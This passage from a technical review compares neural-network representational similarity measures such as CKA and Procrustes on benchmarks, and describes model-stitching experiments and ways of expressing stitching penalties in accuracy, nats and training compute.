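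Ding and colleagues conclude that Procrustes is the most consistent of the three measures. It is never far below the best score, but its advantage is small. Over the six language tests it averages 0.58, against 0.56 for CKA and 0.54 for PWCCA. CKA scores highest wherever depth varies but is clearly behind in two rows. The squared variances again explain the deficit in the deleted-components row. In the HANS row, the deficit comes mostly from the late layers. CKA's correlation was 0.66 at layer 7, slightly above the other two, but 0.19 at layer 12, where PWCCA reached 0.57.

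The 100 models in the HANS row differ only in their fine-tuning seed and perform about equally well on ordinary test data, yet their accuracy on HANS ranges from 0 to nearly 60%. The earlier intuition about seeds therefore needs correcting. All three indices detected part of this difference from activations on ordinary sentences, so some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds, which looked like a fault, reflects real differences in behaviour.

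The size of the correlations depends heavily on how much the behaviour varies. Probe accuracy changes a great deal with depth, so any quantity that grows with the number of layers between two representations will do well in the first two rows. Even the difference in layer number, which uses no activations, would probably do well. By contrast, the test on corrupted images compares 100 networks whose ordinary accuracy varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. Both indices are close to useless on this test, which supplies 26,600 of the benchmark's 30,480 comparisons.

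Ding and colleagues also report Kendall's τ, which is easier to interpret. Ignoring ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the proportion of pairs of representations that the index orders correctly. For CKA, this is 84% on the question-answering probe and 58% on antonyms, compared with 50% by chance. Ding and colleagues offer the tests with both kinds of seed as a challenge for future indices.

### ReSi: six tests in three domains

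Ding and colleagues compared three main indices on two model families. The representational similarity benchmark (ReSi) covers 24 measures and 14 architectures on seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests check similarity scores against differences in the models' behaviour, and the other four check them against differences known from how the test was designed.

- **Accuracy difference.** Ten networks differ only in their seed, which gives 45 pairs. Pairs with a larger gap in accuracy should be less similar.
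- **Output difference.** The same pairs should be less similar if their predictions on individual inputs differ more.
- **Label randomisation.** Networks trained on correct labels should differ from networks that had to memorise random ones.
- **Shortcuts.** Some networks see training data with a clue that gives away the label, such as a coloured dot in the image. They should differ from networks for which the dot was uninformative.
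- **Augmentation.** Networks trained on distorted inputs should differ from networks trained on clean ones.
- **Layer monotonicity.** Within one network, layers further apart should be less similar.

The label randomisation, shortcut and augmentation tests use groups of five networks. Klabunde and colleagues checked that the groups behaved differently and dropped those that did not, which removed both sizes of vision transformer from the augmentation test. The score for these three tests is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every pair within a group is rated more similar than every pair across groups. An index that ordered the pairs at random would score about 0.29 with three groups and 0.44 with two. The other tests use Spearman's correlation, with the sign set so that higher is better.

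The table gives results for one network and dataset per domain, which are, in order, GraphSAGE on a graph of Flickr photographs, BERT on the text of film reviews and ResNet18 on images from 100 classes of ImageNet. Jaccard similarity is a variant of the mutual nearest neighbours score with k = 10 that divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list.

| Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA | RSA | Jaccard |
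|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.28 / −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.05 / −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.32 / −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Output difference | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.38 / −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Label randomisation | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.44 / 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 |
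| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.32 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.57 / 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer monotonicity | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure does best on all three types of data. Averaged over all tests, CKA ranks first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. Jaccard similarity, which few researchers had used for this purpose, ranks first for images. Procrustes ranks in the top half for all three, much as it did in the tests by Ding and colleagues. Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or the closely related distance correlation for language models, Jaccard for vision models and neighbour-based measures in general for graphs.

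CKA perfectly separates image classifiers by whether they learned a shortcut, but for BERT it scores 0.38, barely above the 0.29 that a random ordering would score. Although CKA is the top-ranked similarity index for text, a researcher would learn little from it about whether two language models rely on the same shortcut.

Accuracy difference is the hardest test. With 45 pairs, a correlation must reach about 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level, and even that threshold is too lenient because each network appears in nine of the pairs. On graphs, CKA's correlation with accuracy difference averages zero over the ten combinations of network and dataset and is not significant in any of them. Its correlation with output difference averages 0.19. Part of the problem is that accuracy difference can miss differences in output. Two networks that are each right on 90% of inputs have no accuracy gap,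 but they may disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs.

Some rankings also depend on the measures' settings. ReSi includes two versions of the Procrustes distance, which differ only in whether they first scale each representation to the same size. Removing this scaling raises the score for label randomisation in BERT from 0.49 to 0.86, which suggests that memorising random labels changes the size of the activations. Klabunde and colleagues ran GULP with its ridge penalty at zero, where it behaves like CCA, so its weak results are little evidence about how it performs with the positive penalty that Boix-Adserà and colleagues recommend.

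### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended these benchmarks without producing an overall winner. Khandait and Gerken (2026), in *From Layers to Networks*, suspected that comparing one layer at a time discards useful information. They rescale a layer's centered similarity matrix and add a constant so that each row sums to 1, like the probabilities of moving from one input to another. They then multiply the matrices of several layers and compute CKA between the products for two networks. On Ding and colleagues' challenge tests, this raised the Spearman correlation from 0.23 to 0.41 for antonyms and from 0.12 to 0.20 for numbers. (Their table appears to have the headings for Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients the wrong way round.)

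On ReSi's accuracy-difference test, the same measure scored 0.43 for BERT, while ordinary CKA scored −0.06. For SmolLM2, a newer language model tested on the same film reviews, the new measure scored 0.58 and ordinary CKA 0.48. The choice of network thus mattered more than the new method in this comparison. Khandait and Gerken got their best results from layers spread across the network in the accuracy test and from the deepest layers in the output test. If they chose the layers after seeing the scores, the comparison with older measures somewhat favors the new one. They report mixed results on graphs and agree with Klabunde and colleagues that no measure does well on all tests.

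Another design-based test, in *Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025), produced a different ranking again. The paper took 35 vision models from six families, such as supervised convolutional networks and self-supervised transformers, and measured how well each score separates pairs within a family from pairs across families. Its statistic, d′, is the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread. RSA, which did not stand out in ReSi, came first with 3.95, followed by a method that matches individual units (3.59), Procrustes (3.03) and linear regression (2.02). The paper did not test CKA.

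Wu and colleagues conclude that stricter measures discriminate better, but acknowledge that they have only intuition to support the expectation that families should form separate clusters. Linear regression may separate families poorly because networks of different families hold much the same information in linearly related forms. If so, poor separation would be the correct result for someone who wants to know whether one network can use another's activations. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) combines several measures into one score. This score recovered known groupings of vision models and brain areas better than any single measure, but the individual scores are still needed to find out which property of the representations is responsible.

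Other researchers have begun to compare similarity scores with behaviour other than classification. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between language models' representational similarity and their behaviour when they interact, for all four CKA variants tested.

### From rank order to lost performance

This kind of benchmark can validate an index as a way to order networks. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues suggest validating similarity measures against clear differences in behaviour. An index that repeatedly misses a certain kind of difference is a poor choice for detecting it.

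A rank correlation depends only on order, so it can't show how large an accuracy gap a given difference in similarity score corresponds to. Raising every CKA value to the tenth power would turn 0.9 into 0.35 and 0.8 into 0.11 without changing any Spearman correlation in the tables above. The correlations would also stay the same if every accuracy gap were a hundred times smaller.

A curve relating CKA to accuracy loss for one kind of change would not carry over to another. In the test on BERT's last layer, CKA assigns about the same distance to changing the random seed as to deleting 97% of the principal components. Changing the seed has little effect on probe accuracy, whereas the deletion lowers it by 17 points, so no formula that uses only the CKA value can predict both losses.

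High representational similarity scores are more informative about functional similarity than low ones. In the experiments in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, the probability of high functional similarity, defined as an accuracy ratio above 0.95, approached 1 as representational similarity approached 1, but high functional similarity was also frequent when representational similarity was low. These experiments used a representational measure based on usable information, not CKA, so they don't establish a CKA value above which a network is safe to substitute.

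These benchmarks also don't measure how much worse a network performs when another network's activations replace its own. An accuracy gap compares two networks, or two probes, that each use their own activations. If both networks are 90% accurate, the gap is zero whether the second network's later layers can use the first one's activations perfectly or not at all.

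## Substituting layers between image classifiers

Stitching directly measures how much performance drops when one network's later layers have to work with another network's activations. The original experiments used image classifiers, whose performance is easy to state as the percentage of images they get wrong.

### The procedure

1. Take two trained networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Choose a cut in each network. If they share an architecture, the usual choice is the same depth in both.
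3. Choose the family of stitching layers, usually a 1 × 1 convolution or a token-wise linear map. Either one is a matrix M, which acts on the channels of a convolutional layer (each channel is a grid of activations over the image) or on the activations of a token.
4. Find a starting point by least squares. Run training images through both networks and stack the activations into matrices A (sender) and B (receiver), with one row for each position in each image. The matrix M = A⁺B, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, makes ‖AM − B‖ as small as possible. Direct matching stops here.
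5. For task loss matching, improve M by gradient descent on the training images. The gradient passes back through the receiver's frozen layers, but only the stitching layer changes.
6. Measure the error of the stitched network and of the intact receiver on test images. The difference is the penalty.
7. Repeat at other cuts, and with sender and receiver exchanged.

The least-squares initialisation in step 4 comes from Csiszárik and colleagues, who got their most stable results with it. Bansal and colleagues add batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, before and after the convolution. This makes the layer easier to train without expanding the set of functions it can represent.

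The stitching layer has few weights. A 1 × 1 convolution between two layers with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, while an unrestricted linear map between the same layers would have about 4.3 billion.

### Why the stitching layer must be weak

If the stitching layer could compute any function, it could classify each image itself from the sender's activations. For each class, it could then output one fixed set of activations that the receiver's later layers assign to that class. The stitched network would be as accurate as the stitching layer's own classifications, however little the two networks had in common. The penalty would measure only whether the sender's activations contained enough information to classify the image.

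A linear layer can't do this at an early cut, but it can at the last one. In a typical image classifier, all that remains of the receiver there is an average over positions and a linear output layer with weights W. Writing x for the sender's averaged activations as a column, with M now acting from the left, the stitched network computes

W(Mx + b) + c

where b and c are constants. If the rows of W are linearly independent, a suitable M turns WM into any matrix of the right size. The best stitched network is then simply the best linear probe on the sender, and the receiver's weights make no difference to its accuracy. Stitching therefore tests compatibility with the receiver only at earlier cuts, where some of the receiver's nonlinear layers remain.

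Bansal and colleagues stitched together two networks that differed only in their random seed, and enlarged the stitching convolution from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 and then up to 9 × 9, which has 81 times as many weights. The test error hardly changed, so a low penalty between such networks does not depend on a large stitching layer. They also tested retraining all the later layers, using an untrained ResNet-164, a residual network with 164 layers. Freezing its first layers and training the rest from scratch made the untrained layers look much more like trained ones than stitching did, which is their evidence against this method.

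The control with an untrained sender is like the null baseline of a similarity index. Random filters already pass on most of the information the receiver needs at early cuts, so a low penalty there is weak evidence that training gave two networks the same features. The useful measure is how far a trained sender's penalty falls below an untrained sender's at the same cut.

A different control is needed when researchers train the stitching layer on data that neither network was trained on. The layer may then improve accuracy by adapting to the new data, whichever network supplies the activations. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) control for this by inserting the same trainable layer into each network on its own, at the same cut, and training it in the same way. Only an accuracy gain larger than the control's can come from combining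 the two networks.

### The first stitched networks

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014, published at a conference in 2015). They wanted to know whether the differences between separately trained networks are "genuine or just apparent". Their receiver was AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers and misclassifies 43% of the ImageNet validation images. The senders were three networks with similar but not identical architectures, one trained on ImageNet, one on Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one on a mixture of both.

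Without a stitching layer, every combination misclassified more than 99% of the images, close to the error rate of random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. With a linear stitching layer fitted to the ImageNet labels, the penalties in percentage points were as follows.

| Cut after convolutional layer | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
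| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| 5 | 7 | 9 | 22 |

Lenc and Vedaldi conclude that the first two layers hold a generic code for images and that the fifth is more specific to the task. The right-hand column supports the second half of this claim well, since the Places sender is no worse than the others at the first cut and far worse at the last. The zeros in the top row are harder to interpret because there was no untrained sender for comparison, and random filters might have done nearly as well there.

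A related experiment in the paper provided early evidence that the objective used to fit such a map matters. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted linear maps to compensate for turning AlexNet's input images upside down. From the third convolutional layer onwards, a map fitted to the classification task gave a much lower classification error than one fitted to reproduce the original activations, even though the second map reproduced those activations more accurately.

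### Fitting to the activations or to the task

Csiszárik and colleagues studied this difference in 2021. They stitched together pairs of networks with the same architecture but different starting weights, and did this for three architectures. Two of these classified CIFAR-10 images: Tiny-10, the small convolutional network from Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test, and ResNet-20, a residual network. They trained the third, a larger network called Inception V1, to recognise 40 attributes of faces. They reported relative accuracy, which is the accuracy of the stitched network divided by that of the intact receiver.

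Results without the stitching layer were again very poor. The average cross-entropy between the receiver's outputs and those of the combined network was 6.99 for Tiny-10 and 4.69 for ResNet-20. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would score 2.30, so the combined networks were often confidently predicting different classes from the receiver.

An affine stitching layer repaired most of this damage, and the two ways of fitting it compare as follows.

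| | Task loss matching | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Relative accuracy close to 1 at most cuts | Fairly good in the first half of the network, collapses at several other cuts |
| Tiny-10 | No collapse at any cut | Fairly good at almost every cut |
| One example with an unrestricted matrix | 97.7% | 94.6% |
| The same example with most weights forced to zero | 91.7% (84% of weights zero) | 63.6% (80% of weights zero) |

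The last row comes from an experiment that added a penalty on the size of the weights in M. A map fitted to the task kept most of its accuracy with a sixth of its weights, while a map fitted to the activations did not. The task-fitted map also did better when the rank of M was restricted so that only 4, 8 or 16 directions could pass through. Fitting to the activations by least squares keeps the directions that explain the most variance in the receiver's activations, but the receiver's later layers may depend on others. CKA has the same weakness because it weights directions by squared variance.

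None of the tested pairs of networks failed to match. The worst result came from cutting ResNet-20 after its first convolutional layer, where relative accuracy was 80%. Wider networks had higher relative accuracy, and even networks trained on different datasets, ImageNet and photos of celebrity faces, lost surprisingly little accuracy when stitched together.

Task loss matching is the better way to find out whether the receiver can use the sender's activations, but *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues that it isn't the better way to measure similarity.

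### Different seeds and stitching connectivity

Bansal and colleagues worked on the same idea at the same time and learned of the other paper only after finishing their own. They used stitching to test whether successful networks each find their own solution, with incompatible internal representations, or all learn roughly the same features, with better networks learning better versions of them.

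Their simplest test compares two networks, A and B, with the same architecture of L layers. For each i from 0 to L, let Sᵢ consist of B's first i layers, a fitted stitching layer, and A's remaining layers. S₀ is A and S_L is B, and each step between them replaces one more of A's layers with B's. A and B are stitching-connected if every network in the sequence has about the same test loss as A.

Bansal and colleagues conjecture that independent runs of the same training procedure almost always produce stitching-connected networks, even when each run has its own sample of training data. They tested two networks of each of six kinds:

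- ResNet-18, a residual network with 18 layers, at half, normal and double width
- the much deeper ResNet-164
- a plain convolutional network with five layers
- a vision transformer trained on five million synthetic images

At every cut, the stitched network's error on CIFAR-10 was at most 3 points higher than that of the originals. Stitching networks trained on non-overlapping samples, such as separate halves of a dataset, gave a similar result.

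The idea resembles mode connectivity, an earlier finding that a continuous low-loss path through weight space often connects two trained networks. The stitching sequence consists of separate steps instead of a continuous path, but each step is easy to interpret because all but one of its layers come unchanged from A or B. Bansal and colleagues add that the stitching layer can be merged into its neighbour, so that every Sᵢ has the original architecture. This works in a plain chain of convolutions, but not in general in a residual network, where a shortcut also carries the stitching layer's output around the next convolutions.

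A large network can fit its training data with an enormous number of weight settings, and nothing in the loss function favours settings with compatible layers, so the result is surprising. But two networks per architecture on one small dataset are limited support for a claim about "almost all" training runs. Csiszárik and colleagues' worst case is also hard to reconcile with that claim, because at a relative accuracy of 80%, a receiver that normally gets 90% of images right loses 18 percentage points. Width might explain the discrepancy, since ResNet-20 has only 16 channels in its early layers and ResNet-18 has 64.

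### Different training objectives and labels

To test a larger difference than a change of seed, Bansal and colleagues compared ordinary supervised networks with self-supervised ones, which learn from unlabelled images, for example by giving two distorted copies of a photograph similar representations. A linear classifier trained on top then predicts the labels. They used three self-supervised methods, SimCLR, SwAV and DINO, on ImageNet. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and all reached about 75% accuracy except SimCLR, which reached 68.8%.

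The self-supervised senders could replace the early layers of a supervised receiver at every cut, with penalties of up to 5 points across these experiments. On CIFAR-10, a SimCLR network and a supervised network could each act as sender to the other, with a penalty of at most 3 points. Penalties between two supervised networks with different seeds were in the same range.

Next they kept the images of CIFAR-10 but made the labels less informative. One sender learned only to tell animals from objects. Others learned with 10%, 50% or all of their labels randomized. The receiver was an ordinary ten-class network. The first half of each sender's layers served the receiver as well as its own layers did, except in the sender trained on entirely random labels. This exception shows that training a sender does not guarantee success at these cuts.

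Later layers were less interchangeable. This agrees with the 2014 result for the sender trained on Places, and would be expected if networks discard distinctions that their labels don't require. For example, a network trained only to separate animals from objects can do so without distinguishing cats from dogs in its final layers.

### When the sender is better than the receiver

In the remaining experiments, the sender and receiver differed in quality. If better networks learn better versions of the same features, a strong sender should improve a weak receiver. Bansal and colleagues tested this by varying three things in ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10.

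In the comparison of training-set sizes, the receiver was trained on 10,000 images and the senders on 5,000, 10,000 or 25,000. The 25,000-image sender lowered the error below that of the intact receiver, so its penalty was negative. The 10,000-image sender serves as a control, because any benefit from fitting the stitching layer would appear with it too. The amount of data made little difference in the first few layers and the most in the middle ones.

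In the comparison of training times, the receiver had trained for 80 epochs and the senders for 40, 80 or 160. Senders that trained longer were better, so the receiver could still use representations from the later stages of training. Early layers reached their final quality sooner than late ones. In the comparison of widths, senders with more channels improved narrower receivers, but narrow senders did not improve wider receivers.

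The data experiment led to the prediction that, if some layers need few examples, a network should do well when those layers learn from a small dataset and the rest from a large one. Bansal and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 images, froze the layers at its two ends, about half the total, and trained the others on the full dataset. Its accuracy came within 2 or 3 points of that of a network trained entirely on the full dataset. A similarity index would not have led to this experiment, because it does not show which of two layers is good enough to keep.

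### CKA and stitching on the same networks

Bansal and colleagues computed CKA in most of these settings as well.

| Networks compared | CKA across layers | Stitching |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | Varies, as low as 0 | Penalty of at most 3 points |
| SimCLR and supervised, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 to 0.9 | Penalty of at most 3 points |
| Less and more training data | As low as 0 (5,000 against 25,000 images) | Negative penalty (25,000-image sender, 10,000-image receiver) |
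| Quarter and double width | 0.7 to 0.9 | Wider sender improves a narrower receiver |
| 80 and 160 epochs | High | Longer-trained sender improves the receiver |
| Untrained and trained | Higher in early layers | Low penalty at early cuts, high at late cuts |

CKA and layer substitution disagree most clearly in the SimCLR row. CKA rates the self-supervised SimCLR network as less similar to a supervised network than a second supervised network is, with scores as low as 0.35 in some layers. Yet a supervised network loses no more accuracy when it receives SimCLR layers than when it receives layers from another supervised network. Bansal and colleagues infer that the two representations differ only in directions that do not matter for classification. An experiment by Csiszárik and colleagues, in which CKA fell while accuracy held steady, shows that such differences are possible.

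The measures largely agree in the last two rows. The zeros in the CKA column may be explained by a finding from Thao Nguyen and co-authors, which Bansal and colleagues cite, that the blocks of similar layers in large networks differ between seeds. If the few images that dominate those blocks differ between two networks, CKA can be close to 0 even though the networks treat nearly all other images alike.

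The table is less convincing as a comparison of methods. Bansal and colleagues favour stitching partly because its results fit the intuition that good networks learn similar representations. But they also use those results as evidence for the intuition, so the agreement cannot also show that stitching is more accurate. This problem does not affect the penalties themselves. The receiver can use the sender's layers with a penalty of 3 points, which a CKA of 0.35 for the same layers would not have predicted.

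### Asymmetry

CKA is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two representations is better, as a variant of the four-input example illustrates. The task is again to output the sign of u₂ (plus, minus, plus, minus). Network A, with units √3·u₁ and u₂, classifies all four inputs correctly. A weaker network, W, has a single unit with activations 0.87, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.29, and its later layers output the sign of that unit. W misclassifies input 3, so its accuracy is 75%.

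| | Sender A, receiver W | Sender W, receiver A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the intact receiver | 75% | 100% |
| Accuracy with the best affine stitching layer | 100% | 75% |
| Penalty | −25 points | 25 points |
| Linear CKA | 0.42 | 0.42 |

When A is the sender, the stitching layer passes u₂ to W's later layers, which answer correctly every time. In the other direction, the stitching layer receives the same value for inputs 2, 3 and 4, so it cannot distinguish input 3 from the other two.

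*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* generalizes this by proving that, when the loss is cross-entropy, the penalty equals the information about the labels that the receiver's representation offers beyond the sender's. "Information" here means what the receiver's later layers can use after an allowed stitching layer. The formula replaces negative penalties with zero, so a sender that does better than the receiver's own representation gets the same score as one that only matches it.

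The direction of stitching matters because one layer's activations may determine another's but not the reverse. For example, a network computes each layer from the one before it, so the earlier layer's activations always suffice to produce the later layer's, but the later layer can discard information needed to recover the earlier one. The paper therefore calls two representations functionally similar only if there is a good stitching layer in each direction, and it uses the lower of the two relative accuracies as the score.

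The paper fitted stitching layers in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. The two layers in each pair were of the same broad type, either convolutional or fully connected. The difference in relative accuracy between the two directions was most often near zero, probably because many pairs were neighbouring layers, but it was large for a substantial minority. Mai and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between much larger networks. CLIP, a comparatively weak image network, did well when it received activations from stronger networks, but a stronger network that received CLIP's activations did not reach its own usual performance.

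A study that reports substitution in only one direction can therefore mislead, because a large network's layers may work well in a small network even when the small network's layers are useless in the large one.

### Limits of the method

Stitching takes more computation than an index such as CKA, which needs one pass of the inputs through each network. Stitching requires a separate training run for every pair of networks, cut and direction, so comparing ten networks at nine cuts takes 810 runs (90 ordered pairs × 9 cuts). Bansal and colleagues warn that networks with different architectures need a carefully chosen family of stitching layers, because their activations may differ in shape as well as content. Their experiments cover only images.

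Because the penalty depends on the task, a low penalty on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee a low penalty on a task that needs finer distinctions. According to *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, however, two representations that are fully interchangeable for a detailed task are also interchangeable for any coarser task whose labels can be derived from the detailed ones. The paper tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups, by keeping the networks fixed and training new output layers for the groups. Relative accuracy was higher for the groups than for the classes, apart from rare exceptions at the top of the scale. A researcher who does not know the eventual task should therefore measure the penalty on the most detailed labels available, although even these may leave out distinctions that the task needs.

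Finally, gradient descent may miss the best stitching layer. Csiszárik and colleagues tested this by fitting the layer 100 times at each of several cuts between one pair of networks, starting half the runs from random weights and half from the least-squares solution. At later cuts in Tiny-10, relative accuracy hardly depended on the starting weights. After layer 2, relative accuracy ranged from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. Some random starts got stuck in poor solutions, while runs that started from the least-squares solution did consistently well.

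Mai and colleagues found an even larger effect when they stitched DINOv2 into SigLIP2, two large image networks with different training data and objectives, and tested them on satellite photographs. They cut after layer 2 of 24 and used a small nonlinear stitching layer. Task loss matching from random weights reached 25.1% accuracy. When they first trained the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's final activations, and only then on the task, accuracy rose to 51.7%. A linear probe on the intact receiver scored 53.5%, so the apparent penalty for stitching shrank from 28 points to 2. They attribute the 25.1% result to the long chain of frozen layers that the gradient has to pass through before it reaches the stitching layer.

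A measured penalty is only an upper bound, so a researcher who finds a high one, especially at an early cut, should try other starting points before concluding that the receiver cannot use the sender's layers.

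## Measuring the cost of a substitution in accuracy, nats and training compute

The penalties given so far are mostly in percentage points of accuracy, because most stitching experiments used image classifiers. Researchers usually measure language models by cross-entropy loss, and some convert that loss into the amount of training needed to reach it. The same substitution can look negligible in one unit and severe in another.

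### Accuracy points and relative accuracy

Suppose stitching lowers one receiver's accuracy from 95% to 90% and another's from 60% to 55%. Both now make 5 more mistakes per hundred inputs, but this doubles the first receiver's mistakes and increases the second's by only an eighth.

| | 95% to 90% | 60% to 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 5 | 5 |
| Mistakes, as a multiple of the receiver's own | 2.00 | 1.13 |
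| Relative accuracy | 0.947 | 0.917 |
| Relative accuracy above guessing (ten classes) | 0.941 | 0.900 |

The second loss looks worse in relative accuracy, which is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's, but the first looks much worse in the ratio of the stitched network's mistakes to the receiver's. Accuracy points are the right unit if every mistake is equally bad. The ratio of mistakes better reflects lost progress, since the last few points of accuracy are usually the hardest to gain.

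Relative accuracy also depends on the number of classes. If the receiver is 95% accurate, random guessing scores 0.11 with ten classes and 0.53 with two, so a score of 0.6 is far above chance in the first case but only slightly above it in the second. A threshold can be lenient even when it is high. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* counts a relative accuracy above 0.95 as high functional similarity, which allows the error of a 95% accurate receiver to rise from 5% to almost 9.75%.

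A penalty of zero percentage points is easy to understand but hard to distinguish from a small penalty. Suppose the test set has 10,000 images, and on 300 of them exactly one of the two networks, stitched or intact, is right. The standard error of the penalty is about √300/10,000, or 0.17 percentage points, so a penalty of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

### Cross-entropy in nats and bits

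Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class, so it depends on how large p is. If stitching lowers p from 0.9 to 0.6 on every input, accuracy stays at 100% but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51 nats. Conversely, with two classes, lowering p from 0.51 to 0.49 on every input takes accuracy from 100% to zero but adds only 0.04 nats.

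A loss of confidence matters when a system uses the probabilities, for example when a language model samples its next word or a classifier passes uncertain cases to a person. If only the top answer counts, the extra cross-entropy has no immediate effect, though the network is closer to making mistakes.

A few inputs can dominate cross-entropy. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, the loss on that input is 13.8 nats, so one such input per hundred adds about 0.14 nats to the average. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering*, where they trained language models and then deleted the parameters that held a chosen kind of knowledge. After deleting Spanish from a bilingual model, they fitted a correction to its output scores before computing the loss, because extremely low probabilities would have made the deletion look more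 thorough than it was. After deleting biology from another model, they compared losses token by token and found that the error had risen broadly, not just on a few outliers. Both methods would be useful for a stitched network with a high cross-entropy.

The rest of this comparison uses an invented language model. The intact receiver has a loss of 3.00 nats per token and the stitched model has a loss of 3.10, so the penalty is 0.10 nats, or 0.14 bits, per token. Language-model papers often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss in nats. Guessing uniformly among 20 tokens, for example, gives a perplexity of 20. Stitching raises perplexity from 20.1 to 22.2, or by 10.5%. A 0.10-nat penalty causes the same percentage increase whatever the original loss, because e^0.10 = 1.105. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token falls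 from 5.0% to 4.5%.

Perplexities from real stitching experiments convert to nats in the same way. *Represented but misread* (2026) joins the lower layers of a base language model to the upper layers of a further-trained version, and vice versa. The further training started from the base model's weights, so the paper uses no stitching layer. The stitched models' perplexities range from 6.0 to 6.7 for Apertus and from 8.2 to 9.4 for OLMo 2. The best and worst stitched models therefore differ by 0.11 nats for Apertus and 0.14 for OLMo 2. The paper cites these perplexities to show that the stitched models still write fluent text. They are low enough to show that, but we can't judge from fluency whether 0.1 nats is a small loss.

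Nats per token are also hard to compare between receivers with different vocabularies. A model that splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens has more to predict at each step. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters or bytes avoids this problem.

### Share of loss recovered

One way to put a loss in context is to compare it with the loss of a badly damaged model. If L is the stitched loss, L₀ the intact loss and L_floor the loss of the damaged model, the share of loss recovered is

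(L_floor − L) / (L_floor − L₀)

The share is 100% if the substitution leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if it raises the loss as much as the damage does. It depends heavily on the choice of damage. In the table, the first floor is the loss from guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens, and the other two are made-up but plausible values.

| Floor | Loss at the floor | Share recovered when L = 3.10 |
|---|---|---|
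| Uniform guessing | 10.82 | 98.7% |
| Untrained sender, late cut | 7.00 | 97.5% |
| Untrained sender, early cut | 3.15 | 33% |

For stitching, the most informative floor is an untrained sender, which Insulla and colleagues also propose using to measure unwanted learning by the stitching layer. The share then measures how much of the benefit of trained early layers the sender provides. But at early cuts, random layers do nearly as well as trained ones, so the formula divides by a very small number. Raising the last floor in the table by 0.01 nats changes the share from 33% to 38%.

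Interpretability researchers have mostly used a much worse floor, setting all the activations at the layer to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) object in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this damages a language model so badly that even a very poor replacement gets a high score. When they replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder they had trained on them, they recovered 98.2% of the loss by this standard.

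### Equivalent training compute

Gao and colleagues consider it more natural to ask how much pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, GPT-4 with activations rebuilt by the autoencoder matched a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) describes this as "roughly 10x less compute". The experiment resembles stitching a network to itself, with the autoencoder in place of the stitching layer. The autoencoder replaced activations at only one layer, five sixths of the way through the network.

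The conversion relies on a scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute C:

L(C) = E + K·C^(−γ)

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used, and L − E is the reducible loss. For the invented model, suppose γ is 0.05 and the reducible loss is 1.30 nats, which makes E 1.70 nats.

1. The stitched model's reducible loss is 3.10 − 1.70 = 1.40 nats.
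2. If a model with a fraction r of the compute has this loss, then 1.40/1.30 = r^(−0.05).
3. Solving for r gives (1.30/1.40)^20, or about 0.23.

With a 3% increase in loss, the stitched model therefore matches one trained with about 23% of the training compute.

Gao and colleagues' two figures, 98.2% of the loss recovered and 10% of the compute, can likewise both be true. On the invented model's curve, 10% of the compute corresponds to a penalty of 0.16 nats. If setting the activations to zero adds 8.8 nats, which is plausible for a language model damaged that badly, the penalty is 1.8% of that increase.

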